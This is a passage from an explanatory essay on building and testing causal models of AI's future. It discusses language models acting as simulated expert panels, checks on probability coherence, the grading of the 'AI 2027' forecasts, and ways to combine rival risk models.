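Most of the language models treated the stated causes as almost sufficient to produce the effect, and gave less weight than people did to causes the text didn't mention. To measure this, Dettki and colleagues fitted the noisy-OR rule to the answers and subtracted the leak, which represents the unmentioned causes, from the average strength of the stated causes. A score of 1 means each stated cause always produces the effect, and the effect never occurs without one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to 1, and most models scored higher than people.

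An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that either an incident or a public campaign could lead a government to adopt licensing. One forecaster gives each cause a 95% chance of doing so by itself and puts the leak, the probability of licensing with neither cause, at 2%. Another gives each cause 60% and puts the leak at 20%. After an incident without a campaign, the first forecaster puts the probability of licensing at 95% and the second at 68%. Few people who follow politics would be as confident as the first forecaster.

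The same assumption makes explaining away stronger. Suppose both forecasters give the incident and the campaign a 50% chance each, and then learn that licensing is in force. For the first forecaster, the probability of an incident is now 98% if there was no campaign and 51% if there was one, a gap of 47 points. For the second, the figures are 77% and 56%, a gap of 21 points. Both calculations are correct, so a language model that explains away more strongly than people do may only be leaving out other causes. Treating independent causes as related is a clearer error, because no choice of probabilities in this graph can justify it.

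Dettki and colleagues point out that they didn't specify in their prompts whether to consider unmentioned causes, so the models may have taken the text literally while people also considered causes outside it. A modeller can handle this the same way as with human experts, by asking separately for the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present.

### A Delphi study without people

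Testing the probabilities that language models supply is harder. In 2024, researchers found that language models with access to search, or several models combined, predicted outcomes almost as accurately as human crowds on questions that were later resolved. But many of the numbers in a risk model can't be checked against an outcome. For example, nobody will observe the true chance that a criminal with a specified AI system succeeds against a specified company.

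In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) therefore tested simulated experts indirectly. They prompted a language model to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gave an estimate with written reasons. Another copy of the model, acting as mediator, summarised the answers without attributing them, and the five then revised their estimates. A conventional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Rerunning SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes per model, and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1.

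To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels to predict known results. They described a set of AI systems, gave all but one of their scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, and asked for an estimate of the missing score. Across three benchmarks, the two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When they hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the predictions on two of the three benchmarks no longer tracked the true scores at all.

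The models don't seem to have relied mainly on memorised scores. On Cybench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 was wrong by 19 points on average when it had to recall scores without seeing other scores, compared with 4.5 points in the main test.

These results show that the simulated experts can use relevant information. But estimating one missing score from a list of similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up ransomware. The test also used only the first round of answers, so it did not measure whether the discussion helps. The simulated experts also judged their own uncertainty poorly, giving ranges that contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark and model.

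### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their simulated panels with human experts. In SaferAI's malware pilot, the two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of the group with the higher estimates, and Claude Opus 4.1's panel came within 13. When human groups disagree this much, a simulated panel can match one closely and still be far from the other, so such agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

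In the ransomware study, the simulated panels' probability estimates were close to the humans', but their quantity estimates were not always close. The table gives the median final estimates for criminals with the most capable AI system in the study.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

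Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attacks for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. SaferAI's own simulated experts had differed from the humans in the other direction, giving much lower quantities. A modeller therefore can't correct for the difference by scaling every simulated estimate by a fixed factor.

Long-range forecasts had similar problems. Lorenz and Fritz reran a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the specialists. For 2300, the two panels' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Adding observations from after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's estimates by 11% to 28%. This shows that a simulated panel can respond to new data, but Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change was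 right.

### Five personas, one view

Averaging several experts' estimates works best when their errors are independent. If five experts are each typically wrong by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by about 4.5 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average is typically wrong by about 9.6 points, and adding 95 more such experts only reduces this to 9.5.

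Simulated experts that run on the same language model look much more like the second case. Their personas seem to add some variety to their reasons but little to their estimates. On the ransomware questions, different personas on one model gave first estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models shrank only to 4.4. In the malware pilot, replacing the five specialists with five copies of a generic superforecaster changed the panels' estimates by just 2 to 3 points.

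Discussion can also remove a useful minority view. The background sheet for one ransomware question listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those that do. The question could mean either that average or the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000. The human experts used $550,000, while four of the five experts simulated with each model started from $165,000.

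The fifth simulated expert on Claude Opus 4.1 gave a first estimate of $575,000. After the mediator described that figure as unusually high, the expert lowered it to $275,000 because it was an outlier. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts gave first estimates within 6% of $550,000. A panel of five people with different backgrounds could also misread a question, but they are less likely to misread it in the same way.

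Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and how much different language models disagree as signs of uncertainty, because the final spread within a panel is too narrow. A panel should therefore include models from several companies, though models trained on much of the same text may still share mistakes.

### One language model playing a whole workshop

In a more ambitious design, the language model decides the causal model's structure as well as its numbers. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) uses this design in a cross-impact balance study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. The simulated experts chose 15 factors, defined three possible states for each, and scored how strongly each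 state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of every other factor. That makes 1,890 scores, far more than most human workshops could discuss.

The simulated experts also rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Many simulations then varied the scores at random, changing those with low confidence more. The same language model later played stakeholders who chose a preferred future and experts who turned that future into numbers for an energy model.

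Ross and Ross instructed the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but one system wrote the whole conversation, so each expert's opening position could depend on what the others had already said. Scalable Delphi, by contrast, collects each expert's first answer separately. Randomly varying the scores doesn't correct errors that they share. If the language model overestimates how much public opposition slows construction, it will probably do so in dozens of scores, and the simulation will vary the scores around those mistaken values. Ross and Ross mention that different language models could play the experts, which would test robustness better.

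They also keep the full transcript, over 250,000 words, so anyone can trace a decision. This is more than most human workshops offer, but written reasons don't always show what produced a number. On the ransom question, Claude Opus 4.1's simulated experts never mentioned the $165,000 in their stated reasons. Lorenz and Fritz found it only in the longer reasoning the model produced before answering.

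### Checking the answers against one another

Without knowing the outcome, an analyst can check whether a language model's probabilities are consistent. For any two events, the probability of the first plus the probability of the second must equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. Suppose a model assigns 40% to a serious incident, 25% to licensing, 15% to both and 60% to at least one. The first two add up to 65% and the last two to 75%, so at least one of the four is wrong. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tested language models with identities like this in 2024 and found their probability judgements incoherent.

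Software can repair such contradictions. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) gives the example of a vision system that reports a 90% chance that an object is a cup but only a 60% chance that it is a container. Since every cup is a container, the second figure should be at least as high as the first. A program could fix this by raising the second to 90%, lowering the first to 60% or setting both to 75%, but consistency alone doesn't show which is closest to the truth.

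The tables of a Bayesian network can't contradict one another in this way, because any probabilities a modeller enters define a consistent set of scenarios. The modeller can instead check the tables by asking the language model for the final forecast directly and comparing it with the network's result. In the licensing example, the tables give a 15% chance of harm. If the language model that filled them in forecasts 40% when asked directly, then some entries are wrong, the graph leaves out a route to harm, or the direct forecast is a poor guess. The modeller can look for the cause before anyone uses the result.

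### Writing a program for the question

A different approach is to let the language model write the causal model and let ordinary software do the reasoning. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. A language model translates the observations and questions into code.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
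3. It lists which variables depend on which.
4. It turns all of this into a small probabilistic program, which is code that generates possible situations at random.
5. Standard software runs the program many times, discards the runs that don't match the observations, and answers the questions from the rest.

The language model proposes several versions at most of the steps before the last, scores them and keeps the best.

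The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Suppose a canoeist is equally likely to be strong or weak, and wins 80% of races if strong and 30% if weak. She wins three races and then loses one. In 10,000 runs, about 512 strong canoeists and 95 weak ones would have exactly these results, so the probability that she is strong is 512 / 607, or 84%, down from 95% before the loss.

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. About 80 people took part in each of the first two experiments. In the third, 20 people judged stories to which others had added unexpected details, such as an energy drink or an injured shoulder. The system's answers matched people's about as closely as two halves of the participants matched each other. Llama 3.1 70B, the language model used in the system, matched people less well overall when it answered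 on its own, even with step-by-step reasoning. The gap was largest for the stories with unexpected details, but the two methods did about equally well on the biathlon stories. On its own, the language model seemed to give too much weight to surprises, such as a fast athlete's single defeat.

The programs also had flaws. Some didn't match the background knowledge that the language model had just written. They mishandled the order of events, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers supplied an example of how to represent time. The language model also invented precise numbers. In one program, an energy drink multiplied an athlete's strength by 1.3. That guess matters little in a story about tug-of-war, but a similar guess about how much AI helps an attacker could determine the result of a risk model.

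### The case for dividing the work

A language model can draw on far more background knowledge than any one expert, while a conventional program keeps track of every case and counts each piece of evidence only once. Dividing the work between them also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. Soru illustrates this with a security camera that classifies a visitor at the gate as a courier or a burglar. If the probability of a burglar is calculated from separate parts, such as the local burglary rate and whether the household expects a parcel, cancelling the order changes one part, and the owner can see how it affects the result. An analyst modelling AI's future could likewise replace one disputed probability without asking for the whole forecast again.

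Correct calculation doesn't fix a program that has the wrong structure. In the licensing example, a program that left out the arrow from incidents to harm could still forecast harm correctly. But it would make imposing licensing look slightly riskier than blocking it, when imposing it is half as risky. Running more simulations would only make that wrong answer more precise.

The advantage over a language model working alone may also be smaller now than in these experiments. Wong and colleagues didn't test leading reasoning models, which they expect to be better both at answering such questions directly and at writing programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady answers about invented variables suggest that strong models may need little help with a three-variable graph. The case for a separate program is stronger for large graphs, because twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million combinations and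 a reader can't tell from a paragraph of reasoning whether a model has weighed them all properly.

No study described here tests whether language models can propose a good structure for AI's long-term future. The sports stories had a few obvious variables, and the researchers measured agreement with people, who may be wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail, which is doubtful for general-purpose AI. A language model has probably been trained on the best-known essays about AI risk, so its graph may repeat their assumptions and omissions.

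Researchers could begin by asking several language models and several groups of specialists to draw causal graphs for the same question without seeing one another's work. Other specialists, who don't know where each graph came from, could then judge which variables matter and which graphs leave them out. This would show whether language models find causes that people miss or mostly repeat the ones people have already written about, though it wouldn't establish which graph is true.

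## How causal models of AI's future are tested

Critics can test a causal model of AI's future in four ways. They can check whether its numbers are consistent with one another, how much its results change when its assumptions change, whether the events it predicts along the way happen, and whether it helps people make better decisions. A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, a model with consistent numbers may still be wrong about the world, and one with inaccurate numbers may still rank two policies correctly.

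### Consistency and sensitivity

Consistency is the easiest property to check. The excerpt that AMTAIR produced from Carlsmith's report failed this check because its probabilities contradicted the overall chance of catastrophe it listed. But passing is weak evidence that a model is correct. In the licensing example, reversing the arrow so that licensing causes incidents gives a model that is just as consistent as the original.

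An analyst tests a model's sensitivity by changing one assumption and keeping the rest. The simple method for predicting when the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's programmers, will arrive suits this test because it has so few parts. It depends on how fast "uplift minus one" doubles, where uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which taken literally is a doubling every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lengthens this to about three and a half months because the last survey followed an unusually strong AI model. Daniel Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Combined with his other estimates, doubling times of two, three and a half, and five months put the Automated Coder about 8, 15, and 21 months away, respectively.

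Jackson and colleagues, in their report on a workshop of 22 experts on AI risk modelling, add that such tests can identify inputs where a mistake matters less, because even large changes to them hardly affect the result. They also suggest calculating Shapley values, which divide responsibility for a result among a model's inputs. If the same inputs matter most whichever expert's numbers the analyst uses, the model is at least coherent. Neither check can find a missing cause, since a variable left out of the model has no effect on its output.

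### A wrong model can give the right date

Suppose AGI requires a thousand times today's effective compute (software level times training compute). In one model, training compute grows fivefold a year and software improves twofold. In another, the two rates are swapped. Both models predict AGI in three years, but if a treaty stopped training compute from growing now, AGI would take ten years in the first model and a little over four in the second. AGI arriving in three years without a treaty wouldn't show which model was closer to the truth, but measuring software progress in the meantime would.

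The forecasts behind "AI 2027" may soon provide a real case of a flawed model whose prediction comes true. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, the year in the scenario's title will look right too, but that would be poor evidence for the equations of April 2025, which ignored diminishing returns to research and contained a bug that exaggerated AI's help.

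Forecasts of rare outcomes are also hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 5%. A decade without one favours the first forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.95, or 1.04 to 1. It would take more than 70 such decades in a row to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but as Jackson and colleagues point out, the catastrophes in AI risk models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help people avoid them.

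Modellers therefore have to look at what should happen before the predicted outcome. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for Anthropic's forecast, which came with few intermediate predictions. It clarifies what Anthropic meant by "powerful AI", then works out what would need to happen in the years up to 2027 for the forecast to be likely, so that readers can judge the forecast before its deadline.

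### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" contained many such predictions, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded the first batch in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives each quantitative prediction a pace. A pace of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase in percentage points.

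| Measure | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall grade was about 65% of the predicted pace, but that figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figures for a sensible reason, which is that they consider computing power less informative about the pace of AI than measures of what AI can do.

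One grade also depends on which version of the prediction is used. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 model that matched the scenario. But the graph they had shared with readers contained an error, and growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there. An outside grader might well have used the graph as the prediction.

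*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. It acknowledges that some of these were easy, and others were vague. The scenario said that companies would update their AI models frequently, but one reader commenting on the grades objected that it never defined "frequently". Another pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that an AI system is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

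In August 2026 the team raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The set of predictions had changed, so the increase doesn't only reflect faster AI progress. The team had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which was far off, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. The August review recorded some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the survey chosen to measure how much the public cares about AI showed no progress.

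The authors graded their own predictions. They published their working and reported unflattering results, but they also chose the measures, the averaging method and which predictions to drop. Outside graders have begun to grade other scenarios. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marks claims from a well-known 2024 series of essays as wrong, open or pending. It does not count AI companies' revenue as a success, despite favourable headlines, because revenue was growing more slowly than the essays had sketched.

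### What the grade can't test

The AI Futures Project also used the grade to forecast AI progress. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. The team moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

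Rescaling the dates in this way assumes that the scenario is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. But the most important causal claim in "AI 2027", that AI will speed up AI research, had little effect on the scenario's events in 2025. Someone who rejected this claim altogether could have predicted revenue and computing power about as well by extending existing trends. The measure most closely related to the claim, AI's speed-up of software research, was behind schedule. The AI Futures Project explains that this was mainly because its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. It made that estimate before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

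The evidence from late 2026 bears more directly on the loop, but it is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of "AI 2027". They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would change the conclusion.

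Naam reached nearly the opposite view in the same month, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the length of these tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than in "AI 2027". METR's estimate was about Anthropic, but Naam used little data from that company, which had not released comparable figures. The two claims are also about different quantities. AI could speed up a company's research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks, in which case task length would be the wrong thing to track.

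The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the move towards earlier dates is justified but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that when growth is exponential, small differences in acceleration can shift the dates by a lot. We will therefore learn more about the loop from one more year of data on research speed than from all the grades for 2025.

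### Wrong inputs or wrong structure

A forecast may fail because the model's inputs are wrong or because the links between them are wrong. Updating the inputs to Davidson's Full Takeoff Model moves its date for AGI from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s, so forecasts can differ by roughly a decade because of their inputs alone.

In a retrospective, Scott Alexander, who helped write "AI 2027", examined which inputs were wrong in Davidson's forecasts and in those of Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report also estimated how much computing power AGI would need. He found that both were close on how much companies would spend on training and on the price of computing power, but they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one.

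Cotra's estimate of the rate of improvement came mainly from a study of one easy image-recognition task. Researchers had already found most of the ways to do that task with less compute, and progress on the hardest tasks was much faster. The mistake is partly in the input and partly in the model's structure. If the rate of improvement depends on how hard the task is, a model with one fixed rate leaves out a cause, and a better estimate of the rate would only hide the omission.

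The earlier dates don't show that the model's structure is right either. They match what many forecasters now believe, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the dates can't yet be checked against the real one. A proper test would run the model on the actual figures for spending, chips and software since 2023 and compare its output with something already measurable, such as how much AI speeds up research. If the output was still wrong with the right inputs, the error would be in the equations.

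Experts' forecasts have a similar record. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the typical expert on its panel was underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark scores. How much it should change forecasts of when AGI will arrive depends on the causal link between benchmarks and useful work, which the scores don't test.

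Forecasters can overestimate one measure of AI progress while underestimating another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A model in which better benchmark scores drive revenue would have to account for scores falling short of the forecasts while revenue exceeded them.

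### Does splitting a question make the answer better?

Nearly every method in the earlier sections divides a hard question into easier ones, on the assumption that this improves accuracy. Donald MacGregor's 2001 review of experiments on estimation only partly supports this assumption. Breaking a numerical estimate into parts helped most when the quantity was extreme and people knew little about it. For more familiar quantities, a direct guess could be as good or better.

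For example, suppose an analyst estimates a quantity by multiplying five factors, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. That is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of three. If all five errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 32.

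Estimates of AI risk fit the favourable case in one respect, since the quantities are extreme and poorly known. But their errors are probably correlated, because someone who overestimates what AI can do will overestimate it at every step of an attack. The experiments also used questions with known answers, and most of those questions were about quantities rather than chains of conditional probabilities, where people must imagine that each earlier step has happened.

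The participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed models were worth building with the data available. Detail can make a result look more precise even though it depends on more guesses. A modeller can test whether a detailed model helps with her own questions by also asking for direct estimates, then comparing the accuracy of the two on the parts that resolve soon.

### Whether people will update as they said

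Researchers will be able to test the conditional trees described earlier in another way from 2030, when their first questions resolve. Each participant said how much an event would change her forecast of human extinction. Once she knows whether the event happened, researchers can ask for her forecast again and compare the actual change with the one she predicted.

One superforecaster said he would raise his probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if AI systems cut many people off from basic necessities by 2030, which he gave a 0.5% chance. These numbers imply that he should lower his estimate to about 0.05% if it doesn't happen, because that scenario accounts for half of his original estimate. If 2030 passes without it happening and he still says 0.1%, then either other news has raised his estimate or the 10% never described how he would react.

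The institute could separate the two only by asking for his forecast shortly before and after the question resolves. Even if he updated exactly as he said he would, that would only show that he knows how he responds to evidence. He could still be wrong about what the event means for extinction.

### Testing a risk model without a catastrophe

Jackson and colleagues' workshop found that even risk models of AI-assisted attacks are difficult to test, although attacks happen every day. Databases of software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI helped to find or exploit them, and estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely between sources. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, researchers will also have fewer attacks without AI to compare with, and may have to recruit people to work without it.

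Randomised experiments can test one link in a causal model at a time. For example, researchers give a random half of a group of novices access to an AI system, set everyone the same hacking task and compare how many in each half succeed. They can then check the result against the causal model's estimate for that step, provided modellers didn't already use the result to set the estimate.

Workshop participants didn't agree on which kind of model to use. Fault trees, Bayesian networks and other methods rest on different assumptions about how harm happens, so two groups studying the same attack may produce results that are hard to compare. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent. Correcting this gets harder as models grow, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

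Some assumptions were reasonable when they were made but are now out of date. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, so that the people maintaining a model can see which ones a new report affects. They also recommend revising the model when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack, and not only on fixed dates. When METR's trial came out, anyone with a record of these assumptions could have looked up which forecasts relied on the AI Futures Project's older estimate of AI's speed-up in early 2025.

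It also matters who checks the models. Some workshop participants wanted AI companies to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them with independent information. Participants also warned against letting an organisation sell services to a company and later audit it. Sarma and colleagues likewise want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But outsiders can't do much without data, and the companies hold most of it. Participants discussed legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have fixed it, and a neutral body to collect reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation safety.

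### Running rival models side by side

If nobody can show which structure is right, modellers can keep several. Jackson and colleagues describe growing agreement at the workshop that AI risk needs many models, as in climate science and the study of epidemics. One way to combine them is Bayesian model averaging, which gives each model a weight and raises the weight of those that predict events better:

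new weight ∝ old weight × probability the model gave to what happened

Suppose that in one model AI research speeds itself up, while in another a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back. The first gives a 40% chance that AI will replace human researchers by 2030, and the second gives 10%. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 25%. The first model also gives a 60% chance that AI will speed up research by a certain amount within a year, and the second gives 30%. If that happens, the first model's weight rises to two-thirds and the combined forecast rises to 30%.

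Weather forecasters can learn good weights because they see a new outcome every day. For AI, the starting weights are mostly judgement and will stay so for years. The AI Futures Project, for example, combines three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. Each forecaster chose their own weights, with most of the weight going to the method based on uplift. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the models share.

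Combining the models' probabilities is safer than averaging their dates. If one model puts AGI around 2028 and another around 2040, the average is 2034, a year that is unlikely in both. For policy questions, keeping the results separate is even more useful. Suppose a limit on computing power for experiments would reduce the probability from 40% to 35% in the first model and from 10% to 2% in the second. That is a reduction of one-eighth in the first model and four-fifths in the second, so whether AI research depends on experiments is a crux in deciding whether to support the limit.

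Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models on how policies rank can matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. If every model ranks better email filters above staff training, a company can start with the filters even if the models give different estimates of yearly losses. But the ranking doesn't show whether either policy is worth its price. Suppose filters would prevent $2 million of losses a year in one model and $20 million in another. If the filters cost $5 million a year, they are worth buying only in the second model.

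The standard of evidence depends on the decision a model informs. A model that covers only a few kinds of attack gives a lower bound on total risk, which may be enough to justify a cheap safeguard. It can't show that an AI system is safe to release, because the danger might come from an attack that nobody modelled.

Sarma and colleagues, whose report was largely drafted by language models under human direction, add that a 20% forecast is of little use to a policymaker unless it comes with an estimate of how her choices would change it. They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would prompt a review of plans, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. An official could then act on a model's intermediate predictions without first deciding whether she believes its final date.
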